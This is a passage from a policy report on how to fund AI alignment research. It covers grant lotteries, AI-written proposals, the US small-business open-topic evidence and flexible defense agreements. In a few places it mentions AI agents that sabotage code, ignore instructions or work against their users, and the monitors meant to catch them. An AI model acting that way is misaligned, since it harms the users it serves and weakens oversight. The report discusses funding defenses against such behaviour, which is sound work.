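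(*v* + *v₀*) × chance of winning − (1 − *k*) × cost of writing.

The competition can sort ideas because a strong proposal takes less effort to write when the idea behind it is good. In the version that Gross and Bergstrom calculate, the effort needed to write a proposal of a given strength is inversely proportional to the idea's value, *v*.

This made-up example leaves out *k* and *v₀* and assumes perfect reviewers. If the idea right at the cutoff is worth 6 points, its owner would spend up to 6 points of effort to win, so every winner has to write a proposal as strong as that person could write with 6 points of effort. Someone with a 10-point idea can write an equally strong proposal with 6 × 6 / 10 = 3.6 points of effort, and gains 6.4. If the funder then makes fewer awards and the cutoff rises to 9, the same person has to spend 9 × 9 / 10 = 8.1 points and gains only 1.9. The funded ideas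 are better on average, but the effort spent on proposals uses up most of their value.

Private rewards make this worse. With the cutoff back at 6, suppose a grant also brings prestige worth 3 points. The applicant at the cutoff will now spend 9 points to win funding for a project worth 6, so science would have been better off without that award.

The model's numbers are illustrative, but two cases fit its prediction. In 2012 two biology divisions of the US National Science Foundation replaced two rounds a year with a single two-stage competition, partly to reduce the workload. Applicants' total work hardly fell, and the divisions dropped the new format. Australia's medical research council halved its application form, yet researchers spent 614 working years on applications in 2014, up from 574 in 2012, according to *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (Medical Xpress,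 2015).

Gross and Bergstrom's results apply best to long-running competitions in which people have learned how much effort it takes to win. In a first alignment call, nobody knows the odds yet, so an early two-page stage may save time. The saving may shrink as applicants learn that only one in eight gets through.

### Letting chance decide

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and the funder draws the winners at random from that group. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, efficiency depends on how many applicants get into the draw, not how many win. A lottery that admits 45% of applicants and funds 15% is as efficient as an ordinary competition that funds 45%. Applicants put less work into getting a place in the draw than into winning a grant, but the funded projects are less valuable on average.

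The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery for its £10,000 small grants since 2022. About 60% of applicants pass the quality check and enter the draw. Applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100, according to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Researchers of Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of winners. Institutions that the academy had rarely or never funded also won grants, but the share of awards going outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose only from 85% to 87%.

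Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, attributed about 500 extra applicants a year to the switch. They used the academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships as a comparison, since more people might have applied anyway, for example because money was short elsewhere. The number of applicants grew in every group they looked at, and fastest among Asian and British Asian applicants.

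Hetan Shah, the academy's chief executive, told Times Higher Education (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025) that the announcement itself had encouraged people who used to rule themselves out. Rejected applicants could also tell their universities that they had passed the quality test and been unlucky. If that makes them more likely to apply again, it would reduce the discouragement that the Dutch study found. But nearly twice as many people now compete, so unless the number of grants also grew, each applicant's odds have almost halved.

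Other trials have found smaller effects. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) funds its top-rated proposals outright and holds a draw among the next tier. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) found that success rates for women, ethnic minorities and disabled applicants moved slightly closer to everyone else's, but the change was mostly not statistically significant and depended heavily on the results of that particular draw. Even a draw among all fundable proposals would have made little difference, because reviewers had already sorted applicants when they decided which proposals were fundable.

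The German fund in the cost example above held its lottery before peer review. In 2024 it received 6,033 short expressions of interest in projects to improve university teaching, drew 500 at random, invited full proposals from those applicants, and funded 152 after peer review. Luebber and colleagues estimated that the whole process cost €4.2 million in people's time, compared with €13.1 million for ordinary peer review. Women's share of the winners rose from 38% to 47%, although the earlier procedure was first come, first served, which is an unusual baseline for comparison.

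An obvious objection to lotteries is that they fund weaker work. The German applicants shared this concern, and only a quarter of them expected a lottery to produce better projects than the conventional method. The German reviewers found the proposals about as good as they had expected, but this is weak evidence about the quality of the research itself. The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because three years were too short to judge results.

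In alignment, I expect the stage at which the draw happens to matter most, because a few projects may be worth far more than the rest. Under the German rule, the best idea in the pool has a 91% chance of being eliminated before anyone reads it. If the NIH evidence carries over, a draw among proposals that reviewers found hard to separate risks much less. An alignment funder could fund the clear favorites, as NERC does, and draw lots for the remaining grants.

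### Hiding names and reserving places

Blinded review removes the applicant's name from the proposal. In an experiment described in *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*, researchers sent the same economics manuscript to hundreds of reviewers. Only 10% recommended acceptance when the manuscript carried an obscure author's name, compared with 59% when it carried a Nobel laureate's.

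Journal papers are easier to blind than grant proposals, because a paper is finished, while a grant funder needs to know whether the team can do the work. Track record was one of the Alignment Project's criteria for that reason. But a funder could hide names from reviewers of the first two pages and show them to reviewers of full proposals. Unknown applicants would then at least reach the stage where they get help. In a field this small, reviewers will still recognize some applicants' ideas, especially those of regular applicants.

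A funder can also reserve some awards for first-time applicants. In 2023 NERC merged its scheme for new investigators into its general grants, and the share of applicants in their thirties fell from 30% to 24%. Their share of the awards hardly changed (25% before, 27% after). The separate scheme may have done more to persuade younger people to apply than to help them win, though the numbers are small and NERC introduced its lottery at the same time.

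Rules that favor newcomers help different people depending on how the funder defines a newcomer. The European Research Council reserves its Starting Grants for people two to seven years past their PhD, and applicants in one study reported three to five publications a year, according to *Getting funded in a highly fluctuating environment*. That rule helps young researchers who already publish often. An alignment funder that wants outsiders would have to reserve places for people of any age who have never had alignment funding.

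### Many small grants or a few large ones

The Alignment Project could have funded 180 projects with the same money if its average grant had been £150,000, a third of its actual size. Applicants' chances of winning would then have risen from 7.5% to 22.5%. Bol and colleagues favor smaller grants for more people in fields where equipment is cheap. American medical research has instead moved toward concentrating its funding, and the top 1% of researchers now hold about 10% of NIH project funding, according to *Individual Research Behaviors and Research Funding Acquisition Across Fields and Career Periods*.

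Funders can also award small grants quickly. An Australian health program awarded 21 grants from a budget of AU$1.2 million, about AU$57,000 each, and told winners within eight weeks, according to *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*.

Some alignment work, such as mathematical theory, needs little besides salaries, while experiments on large models need expensive computing. A grant of £150,000 pays one researcher for about eighteen months, which is awkward for recipients who need to hire. Gross and Bergstrom's model does not cover grant size. A sensible compromise is to make many small first grants and reserve larger ones for the recipients who do well, although the second step will favor people the funder already knows.

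### When AI writes the proposals

All of these rules assume that a good proposal is hard to write, but AI has made it much easier. In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026), a researcher describes giving an AI model the title and aim of a failed application. After about twenty more prompts, the model had produced a draft that the researcher thought could win with some polishing.

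Grant applications to 12 funders in six countries rose 17% from 2022 to 2024 and 57% from 2022 to 2025, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* The growth ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. It has sped up again in 2026, according to early data in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded*. AI is probably not the only cause. Science|Business' *Surge in proposals coincides with rising use of generative AI tools* points to other factors behind the rise in bids to the EU's main research program, where success rates in some calls fell as low as 2%.

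If the Alignment Project's 800 applications grew by 57%, it would have 1,256, and 60 awards would cover fewer than 5% of them.

AI may at first help newcomers to alignment, who can get help from it with the vocabulary and format that regular applicants already know. But in Gross and Bergstrom's model, the competition works only because a strong proposal takes more work to write when the idea is weak. If AI makes every proposal fluent and easy to write, reviewers learn less from the text, and the applicant's record is the easiest thing to look at instead. RoRI suggests that funders use AI to build profiles of applicants and check applicants' claims against them, but warns that such systems could concentrate money on people who have already succeeded.

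The ideas in proposals may also be getting more alike. *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a study of 5,700 confidential US proposals and 131,000 awards from 2021 to 2025, which linked the use of language models to more generic ideas that often repeat earlier projects. For a funder that opened its call to get unfamiliar ideas, this is a worse problem than the extra reading.

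The NIH responded in July 2025 by limiting how many applications a researcher can submit in a year, according to 404 Media's *The NIH Is Capping Research Proposals Because It's Overwhelmed by AI Submissions*. Such a cap mostly restrains people who apply often, so it should do newcomers little harm, but it does not make the remaining proposals easier to tell apart. To tell them apart, a funder could interview shortlisted applicants or pay them for a few weeks of trial work. Either would cost more per applicant than reading proposals but would let applicants without a track record show what they can do.

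## Small-business research contracts with fixed and open topics

The US government already buys similar trial work from small companies. Under its Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR), agencies pay firms to spend a few months testing whether an idea could work, then pay some of them more to build a prototype. The program also offers probably the best evidence on whether a funder should define the problem or let applicants propose one, because the Air Force ran both kinds of competition side by side.

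### Three phases and a lapse

Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program in 1982. Any federal agency that spends at least $100 million a year on outside research must set aside 3.2% of that money for it. Eleven agencies take part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). A companion program takes another 0.45% from the biggest agencies and requires firms to share the work with a university or other research institution. The two programs awarded $4.4 billion in fiscal 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Small Business Research Programs* (September 2026).

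Phase 1 pays for a feasibility study that usually lasts six months. Phase 2 pays for a prototype and lasts about two years. The legal limits on these awards are $305,000 and $2 million, which Cohen et al. (2026) call modest next to federal procurement or venture capital. Phase 3 is the hoped-for sale to private customers or to an agency. It comes with no SBIR money, but an agency can sign a Phase 3 contract without holding another competition. An SBIR technology reaches military users only if some part of the Defense Department later signs a contract with the firm outside the program.

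The programs' legal authority expired on September 30, 2025. Agencies continued existing awards but made no new ones for more than six months. By March 2026, small defense firms were "running on fumes", according to a lobbyist who works with them, quoted in *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization* (Zhang, 2026). On April 13, President Trump signed a law extending both programs to September 30, 2031.

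### The Air Force tries open topics

Traditionally, the Air Force told small firms exactly what it wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. The government calls these requests conventional topics. They are fixed because the applicant can choose only the solution.

Officials worried about this approach because some firms won award after award without ever producing anything the military used, and because the large defense contractors were falling behind. In 1976 those contractors produced about 15% more innovations than similar firms outside defense, measured by patents and their citations. By 2019 they produced 15% to 40% fewer, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*.

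In May 2018 the Air Force added an open topic to its regular rounds. Firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. An open Phase 1 award paid about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine months under a fixed topic. The firm had to look for a possible buyer in the Air Force, then write a report on whether its idea was feasible.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024; published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2025) compared fixed and open topics using records of 21,365 proposals from 6,701 firms between 2003 and 2019. Its main sample is the 2,283 firms that had never won an SBIR award and applied in 2017–19, when the two kinds of topic overlapped. Rathje worked for the Air Force and Howell was an unpaid government employee during the research, so they were not complete outsiders.

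Proposals for both kinds of topic went through the same review process. Officials independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential, and the Air Force funded those with the highest total scores until the money ran out. The researchers could therefore use a regression discontinuity around the cutoff in each competition.

The researchers found no sign that officials had manipulated scores to help favored firms win. Scores did not bunch just above the cutoff, and firms on either side of it had similar histories. A single official would also have had trouble fixing the result, because the separate scores often disagreed. For 81% of applicants, at least one score conflicted with the final decision, as when a losing firm's team scored higher than a winning firm's team.

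The table shows how much winning changed a firm's chances by January 2023, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Winning an open award | Winning a fixed-topic award |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside SBIR | +11.4 | −8.6 (could be chance) |
| Venture capital investment | +12 | No effect |
| Any patent | +8.9 | Negative, weak evidence |
| Patent of above-average originality | +7 | No effect |
| Further SBIR awards | No effect | About triple the average rate, weak evidence |

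(A patent counts as original if it cites earlier patents from a wide range of fields.)

About one firm in six in the sample went on to get a defense contract outside SBIR, so an 11.4-point increase is large. That means roughly nine open awards, or about $440,000 of Phase 1 money, produced one additional defense supplier. The estimate has a wide margin of error, but the result held up when the researchers looked only at the two firms on each side of the cutoff, added more controls, and measured contract dollars instead of whether a firm won a contract.

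Firms that applied to fixed topics were more likely to get defense contracts and patents than firms that applied to the open topic. But winning a fixed-topic award did not raise a firm's chances of getting either. An agency that looked only at its winners would have thought the fixed topics were a success.

These figures count a later contract even if it is for a different technology. Aevum, a company that designs rockets launched from drones, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September. Two months of feasibility work is unlikely to have led to that contract. Losing firms could also have had contracts in progress, so such cases should roughly cancel out in the comparison, but they make the measure noisy.

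### Why such small awards might matter

Surprisingly, $50,000 and a written report could change a company's future. Howell and colleagues think a firm that has found a possible buyer in the Air Force can point to that buyer to persuade investors and other parts of the military. About half of the later contracts came from services other than the Air Force. Investors may also be betting on a Phase 2 award, which averages about $830,000.

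The best-known winner is Anduril, a venture-funded weapons company whose first US government contract was an open award in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had at least $756 million in defense contracts. Anduril might well have broken into the market without the award, and a funder can't predict how the next winner will do from one company that grew this fast.

The larger Phase 2 awards had no measurable effect of their own, but cancelling them could still do harm, because the chance of winning one may be part of what makes Phase 1 valuable.

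### Different topics or different firms?

Nearly 10% of the firms that applied to open topics had already raised venture capital, compared with 2% of those that applied to fixed topics, and more of them were based near San Francisco, Boston or New York. If the type of firm explains the results, the Air Force could have kept its fixed topics and advertised them in Silicon Valley. Howell and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways.

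The researchers first adjusted for each firm's age and size and for 25 narrow classes of technology, and the results hardly changed. The gains in defense contracts and original patents appeared among the older firms, so young, small firms did not drive the results. Differences that the researchers couldn't measure might still matter. Under the most pessimistic assumptions in the literature, these would account for about half of the gap in defense contracts and venture capital between open and fixed awards.

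Another test compared broader and narrower topics among the fixed ones. The researchers used software to convert each proposal's summary into numbers representing its content, and treated topics with more varied proposals as broader. Winning in the broadest third of topics led to more and better patents than winning in the rest, while winning in a narrow topic reduced patenting. There was weaker evidence that broad topics led to more defense contracts, and no clear difference in venture capital.

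The most convincing test covers 507 firms that applied to a fixed topic and later to an open one. The same firms are in both groups, so differences between firms can't explain the result. Winning an open award raised their chance of a defense contract by 15.1 percentage points and of an original patent by 10.7 percentage points, while winning a fixed-topic award had almost no effect. With controls added, the effect on venture capital could be due to chance.

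Open topics therefore seem to matter for contracts and patents regardless of which firms apply. The gain in venture capital may depend more on attracting firms that investors already like.

### The Energy Department's broad topics

An earlier study seems at first to contradict the Air Force result. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) used a regression discontinuity on ranked applicants to the Energy Department's SBIR program. The data cover the department's renewable energy and fossil fuel offices from 1995 to 2013 (Howell 2019). A Phase 1 award of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital. According to the National Academies, it also raised citation-weighted patents by at least 30%.

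GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2024) classed 92% of the Energy Department's awards from 2019 to 2021 as conventional rather than open-topic, yet similar-looking awards at the Air Force achieved nothing.

Howell and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the Energy Department's topics are much broader than the Air Force's fixed ones. One topic in 2022, for example, covered solar hardware and software in general. Second, the Energy Department reaches more new firms. About half of its winners in 2019 had not won in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the Defense Department. In the Energy study, the gains were much larger for first-time winners, and some appeared only for them.

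GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) found that the government has no formal definition of an open topic and that agencies classify their awards differently. The word "open" is therefore a poor guide to what an agency does, and it is more useful to ask how many kinds of answer a call would accept.

The Energy results also show that a firm can benefit from a grant without the government as a future customer. The department did not plan to buy what these firms made, and they aimed to sell to private customers. The larger Phase 2 grants again did little, and NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* reports no measurable effect apart from a small one on patents. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners didn't apply for a Phase 2 grant.

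### Firms that live off repeat awards

Critics use the term "SBIR mills" for firms that repeatedly win SBIR awards but sell little else. GAO counted 22 firms that each won 50 or more Phase 2 awards from 2011 to 2020. They were fewer than 1% of the firms with Phase 2 awards but received 10% of the money, about $2.5 billion. They had a median of 161 employees, compared with six for firms with 15 awards or fewer.

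These 22 firms reported 89 cents of later sales and investment per Phase 2 dollar, compared with $1.15 for firms with 16 to 49 awards. The 22 firms' awards were also less likely to lead to patents. But they sold slightly more to the Defense Department per dollar, and some of what they make has no other buyer. "You're not going to sell hypersonic missiles at Walmart," the lobbyist told Zhang. NASA officials told GAO that few companies know much about the physics of the sun. Sales figures alone don't show whether a repeat winner is living off the program or is the only firm that can do the job.

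The usual measure of concentration doesn't show when a few firms win repeatedly. GAO summed the squares of each firm's share of Phase 2 awards, as in the example in the first section, and got about 0.001, which is very low. With 6,865 firms in the program, 22 of them can win award after award without changing that number much. Analysts should also report the share of awards that goes to the most frequent winners.

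Agencies vary widely in how much they give to these firms.

| Agency | Awards from fixed topics, 2019–21 | Limit on each firm | Phase 2 awards going to the 22 firms, 2011–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 100% | None | 26% |
| Army | 98% | None | 20% |
| Air Force | 34% | None | 12% |
| NASA | 100% | 10 proposals and 7 Phase 1 awards per round | 10% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 100% | 1 proposal per round | 6% |
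| Health and Human Services | 29% | None | 2% |
| National Science Foundation | 0% | 1 Phase 1 proposal per round | 0% |

Agencies that rely on fixed topics tend to have more repeat winners, possibly because experienced firms know what officials mean by a narrow specification. Limits on proposals also seem to reduce repeat wins, since NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency use only fixed topics but give repeat winners much smaller shares than Homeland Security does. This pattern comes from only a few agencies with different missions, and the Air Force's 12% mostly predates its open topic.

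Nearly all of the firms that applied to the Air Force's open topic in 2020 had won no Air Force SBIR award in the previous three years, compared with about 60% of applicants to its fixed topics in 2019. But the open topic was only two years old, and firms take time to become "SBIR mills" that rely on repeated awards.

### New limits in 2026

Congress has tried to restrain repeat winners before. Since 2023, the most frequent winners have had to turn at least half of their Phase 1 awards into Phase 2 awards and meet a target for later sales. Six firms failed in the first year, and the penalty limited them to 20 new awards a year from each agency, which is more than such firms usually win. Five of the ten companies GAO interviewed said they could meet the Phase 2 target by choosing safer ideas, so the rule may discourage the risky research the program exists to fund.

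The 2026 law left out the toughest proposed restriction, a lifetime cap of $75 million per firm, along with one-time awards meant to bring in more companies. It instead requires agencies to limit the number of proposals they accept from each firm, starting in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The health department now accepts nine a year from each firm, according to NIH's *Notice of Information* (2026). The Defense Department chose a limit of one per firm per topic, according to Autonomy Global's *Show Me The Quan!*, so a company that applies to thirty topics can still send thirty proposals.

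A rule from the Small Business Administration, which oversees SBIR, could matter more. *Updated Minimum Performance Standards for Commercialization* (2026), published in September and effective November 15, covers firms with more than 25 Phase 2 awards in five years. These firms must earn at least 33% of their revenue outside SBIR in the first assessment and 50% from fiscal 2028. Firms that fail can't apply for new Phase 1 awards for a year. Ordinary government contracts count as outside revenue, so a firm with no private customers can still pass.

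These rules will not show whether open topics produce better results across the government. GAO found in 2026 that firms had filed the required sales reports for fewer than half of their past awards.

### Which alignment work is close enough

The studies measured contracts, investment, revenue and patents. A mathematical argument that a training method will keep a model honest could be very valuable and still lead to none of these. A funder therefore has to judge whether the alignment work it is considering resembles the work in the studies.

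The important similarity between the two programs is that firms had paying customers. In the Air Force program, firms often adapted a product they were already developing for private buyers, and the estimated effect on defense contracts was larger for firms outside aerospace and defense (16.4 points, against 9.4 for all firms in the same analysis). In the Energy program, the buyers were private customers rather than the government. Neither study covers work that nobody is likely to pay for later.

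The table sorts some kinds of alignment and evaluation work by this test. The ratings are judgments, because nobody has run the comparison on AI safety firms.

| Work | Possible later customers | Does the Air Force result apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Software and services for testing AI systems | Companies that use AI, frontier labs, government testers | Mostly |
| Monitors that catch AI agents sabotaging code or ignoring instructions | Companies that run such agents | Mostly |
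| Protecting models from theft and attack | Labs, defense agencies | Mostly |
| Tools for seeing what happens inside a model | A few labs | Partly, because there are few buyers |
| Keeping models honest when people can no longer check their work | Nobody in particular, since labs can use published results for free | No |

Alignment research that starts without commercial buyers can later gain them. The AI control research described in the first section began as a nonprofit's agenda, but a bank that lets AI agents write its software has an obvious reason to buy a monitor based on it. Kraprayoon's argument that companies fix the failures that drive customers away is a rough guide to which problems will find buyers.

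A new evaluation company whose biggest customers are the labs whose models it tests has a reason not to upset them. By the Air Force's measures it would be a success, but it would be a poor source of outside scrutiny. A government that wants independent testers would have to buy enough of their work itself.

SBIR's rules would also exclude most of the field. Only for-profit companies with fewer than 500 employees and US owners can apply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025), so nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI are ineligible. Universities can join only as partners of a firm. Some AI startups would struggle too, because companies majority-owned by venture funds can apply only to agencies that have chosen to admit them, and only four agencies had done so by 2024 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Another government could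 copy the open topic without these restrictions, as Britain's Alignment Project more or less did.

### Copying the design

An alignment funder probably shouldn't copy the Air Force's open topic word for word. The Air Force buys everything from software to rockets, so almost any good technology might be useful to it. A call for anything that makes AI safer would attract ordinary AI products presented as safety work. The call for Britain's Systemic AI Safety Grants was narrower than that, and most of the grants still went to projects outside alignment.

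A topic as broad as the Energy Department's solar one looks like a better example to follow. Suppose a government wants better monitors for AI agents. If it requested software that catches a specified list of attacks by one AI model, with a false alarm rate below 1%, existing evaluation groups would probably win the contract. If it requested ways to detect an AI agent working against its user, a fraud investigator or an aircraft safety engineer who would never have applied to the narrow topic might have a good answer.

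The awards could be small. A funder could make 30 awards of $50,000 for $1.5 million, the size of one grant from the US AI Forge program. If the effect were as large as in the Air Force program, three or four more firms would become government suppliers than without the awards. Experiments on large models might need more than $50,000, but a three-month feasibility study often would not.

The funder should also keep the scores of the firms it rejects. Howell and colleagues could do their study only because the Air Force had kept these scores, though the records for 2008 to 2014 were missing because someone had accidentally destroyed them in 2016.

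## Flexible agreements, consortia and the purchase of evaluations

A US agency can pay a nonprofit or university directly for a working tool through an "other transaction", a legal agreement outside the ordinary rules for government contracts and grants. The small-business program does not allow such direct payments.

### Why newcomers avoid ordinary contracts

Most US government purchases follow a rulebook called the Federal Acquisition Regulation. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) names three things that put companies off: an accounting system that only the government requires, worries about who will own the intellectual property, and the time it takes to get a contract. A firm whose costs the government reimburses needs a system that shows, in a form government auditors accept, which hours and what share of its rent belong to the project. A ten-person research group has no other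 use for such a system. It may also fear losing control of software it wrote before the project began.

In an "other transaction" agreement, the two sides negotiate payment, ownership and reporting terms from scratch. Congress first gave this power to the defense research agency DARPA in 1989, then extended it to the whole Defense Department and to prototypes and production. The department's spending through these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. The Congressional Research Service counted 496 transactions in fiscal 2017 and 4,391 in fiscal 2022, according to Potomac Officers Club's *How Alternative Contracting Vehicles Like CSOs and OTAs Are Reshaping the Federal Marketplace*.

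In exchange for the flexibility of an other transaction, the government gives up some protection, mainly its view of what the contractor spends. Ten of the 18 weapons programs that GAO examined planned to return to standard contracts for production, and officials cited better insight into costs as one reason. Ordinary contracts are also becoming easier for newcomers. According to LexBlog, the defense law for fiscal 2026 exempts them from several rules on cost data and accounting, and requires the Defense Department to write guidance on accepting commercial work as evidence of a track record. These changes may reduce the advantage of an other transaction.

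### One award from start to finish

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, uses these agreements for nearly everything. Suppose an Army unit wants to know when an AI agent that handles its supply orders stops following instructions. The office posts a short statement of the problem without specifying a product, and companies reply with a few pages or slides. The office invites the most promising companies to pitch, then asks one or more for a full proposal and negotiates terms.

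The chosen company builds a prototype, and the Army tries it. If the prototype meets the criteria in the agreement, the department can buy it in quantity without another competition, as long as the first award was competitive. Much of the appeal for a small company is that a pilot worth a few million dollars can lead to a long-term customer.

A flexible agreement can also tie the government to one supplier. After a prototype agreement, the Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production deal worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets. The headsets had technical problems. By April 2025, the Army had committed about $1.4 billion and was planning a new competition.

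The short pitch draws many applicants. In fiscal 2023, the Defense Innovation Unit received 1,768 proposals for 33 problems and made 90 awards worth $502 million, an average of $5.6 million each (Edwards 2024, *Defense Innovation Unit Transitioned 10 Commercial Prototypes to DOD Users*). About 5% of proposals won, a slightly lower rate than in the Alignment Project. By then, half of the office's completed prototypes had gone into use.

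The process has slowed as it has become more popular. An award took 137 days on average in fiscal 2021 (Edwards, 2022, *DIU Reports 31% Rise in Awarded Prototype Other Transaction Contracts*) and 197 days two years later, which is a long time for a new company to keep a team together without income.

### Who gets the money

The law ties prototype agreements to "nontraditional" contractors, but that term covers much more than new entrants. Roughly, a company is nontraditional unless it has done defense work in the past year under the strictest version of the government's cost accounting standards. Microsoft qualifies, and most frontier labs probably would too.

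A prototype agreement must meet one of four conditions: at least one nontraditional contractor or nonprofit research institution participates significantly, every significant participant is a nontraditional contractor or small business, parties outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost, or a senior official approves an exception. An established arms maker can therefore qualify by bringing in one nontraditional contractor, whose participation can count as significant if it supplies a single key technology.

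Agreements with at least one significant nontraditional participant received 94% of the money from fiscal 2021 to 2024, about $59 billion. GAO found that the Defense Department doesn't know how much of that reached the nontraditional companies. A large contractor might have kept nine-tenths of the money from an agreement that counted toward the 94%.

The ten biggest recipients got 57% of the total. The table groups them using GAO's figures.

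| Recipient | Amount, fiscal 2021–24 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Four consortium managers | $24.5 billion | 39% |
| Four traditional contractors (Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris, Raytheon) | $8.2 billion | 13% |
| Two nontraditional contractors (Microsoft, AstraZeneca) | $3.2 billion | 5% |
| Everyone else | $27.0 billion | 43% |

A consortium here is a group of companies, universities and nonprofits working on one kind of technology. A manager, usually a nonprofit, recruits members, sends them the government's requests for proposals and passes on the money, so the 39% did not stay with the managers. In four consortia GAO studied, nontraditional companies made up 80% to 85% of the members and led 50% to 60% of the projects.

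Public records don't always show who did the work. In fiscal 2023 and 2024, 395 of 2,431 consortium records listed the consortium's manager instead of the member doing the work. Some consortia add each new project as an amendment to their original agreement, and the federal database copies the original recipient's name into the new entry. Congress gave the department until December 2025 to set up a process for tracking awards to nontraditional and small companies.

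The Defense Innovation Unit has better figures because it mostly deals with companies directly. Doug Beck, then its director, testified to Congress that it had made 531 prototype awards worth $2.4 billion to 411 vendors. More than 91% of the vendors were nontraditional and 68% were small businesses, but only 32% were first-time vendors. An alignment funder that used the Pentagon's definition of "nontraditional" to count newcomers could report 91% when only about a third were new.

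The results of other transactions are also hard to trace. The department reported 48 standard production contracts that had grown out of prototype agreements, but GAO found that only seven of them were standard production contracts. No study of these agreements offers evidence as strong as the Air Force comparison of open and fixed topics, so the case for them rests on who takes part and how quickly work starts.

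### A consortium for AI safety

Kraprayoon wants DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to lead a consortium for AI assurance and security under other transaction authority. AI companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, they would get early use of the results, full commercial rights to them, and government-funded research on problems they face when deploying AI.

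Access to the models would help newcomers a great deal, but the last part of the bargain gives the labs a say in what outsiders study. The government could reserve part of the budget for questions that no company member has proposed. It should also require the manager to publish every recipient, amount and subcontractor, because these details have been hard to reconstruct later for the Pentagon's consortia.

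### X-Labs

The National Science Foundation got other transaction authority in 2022 and is using it for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative to fund independent research teams. The agency sets a broad topic and each team proposes its own mission within it, somewhat like the Energy Department's broad small-business topics.

A team first submits a proposal of at most eight pages. Those the agency invites back give an oral presentation and negotiate a contract. NSF (2026) describes three stages of funding:

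| Stage | Length | Maximum award |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 0: planning and setting up the organization | 9 months | $1.5 million in total |
| Phase 1: research | 24–36 months | $50 million a year |
| Phase 2: further research | 24–36 months | $50 million a year |

The agency pays when a team reaches agreed milestones. Teams propose the milestones and can renegotiate them if the technology changes. Before Phase 1, each team submits small, medium and large budgets so that officials can see what extra money would buy.

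The most unusual requirement is independence. A university can host a team, but by Phase 1 the team must control its own spending, hiring, research direction and intellectual property without needing a parent institution's approval. According to NSF's solicitation, it should be able to make decisions "in days not weeks". Its senior people must work on the project full time.

On December 7, 2026, NSF announced that it intended to select seven teams in the first of five topics, scientific instruments for sensing and imaging. One team, Theia Labs from the nonprofit Convergent Research, wants to map proteins and sugars inside tissue one molecule at a time. Another, based at MIT, is developing microscopes that use AI to read the molecular state of cells from light. At $1.5 million each, the seven teams would use less than 1% of the initiative's money. Most of the rest depends on the review before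 Phase 1.

An alignment version would suit experienced researchers who want to leave a university or a lab and start their own organization, as the founders of Resolution did with philanthropic money. Few people without a track record could win awards of up to $50 million a year. The $1.5 million planning stage is more promising for newcomers because it pays a group to set itself up as an organization. But only Phase 0 teams can compete for Phase 1, so a group that misses the first call in its topic cannot compete for the large awards.

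The rules would exclude some alignment researchers, because all work must take place in the United States and citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea can't be senior staff.

### Governments as customers for evaluations

Governments also buy evaluations, mostly through ordinary contracts. The European Union has put the most work into a single purchase. Its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act on the most capable models, offered €9.08 million in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI systems; harmful manipulation; and harm to society. The sixth pays for software for testing AI agents.

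FAR.AI won the weapons lot with SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, and the nonprofit SaferAI. Three more organizations are subcontractors (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026)). FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for AI companies, will work on harm to society.

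If the lots were equal, each would be worth about €1.5 million. Split among six organizations over three years, that gives each organization about €84,000 a year, roughly the cost of one researcher. In return, the weapons team must run workshops, write risk scenarios, develop new tests, attack frontier models and regularly brief the AI Office. The AI Office may be relying on organizations that philanthropy already supports.

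British purchases are easier to follow because official sites publish each contract. The largest known competition was for a partner to research and test models' hacking skills and ability to act on their own. Rethink Priorities UK, a research nonprofit, beat 17 other bidders, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). Of the 18 bidders, 13 were small or medium-sized organizations. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%.

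The table adds contracts from Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), Contracts Finder (2025), and the procurement site Stotles (*AISI DSIT Offensive Cyber Capability and Agent Safeguards Measurement* and *CNI Monitoring*).

| Work | Supplier | Value | Bids, if known |
|---|---|---|---|
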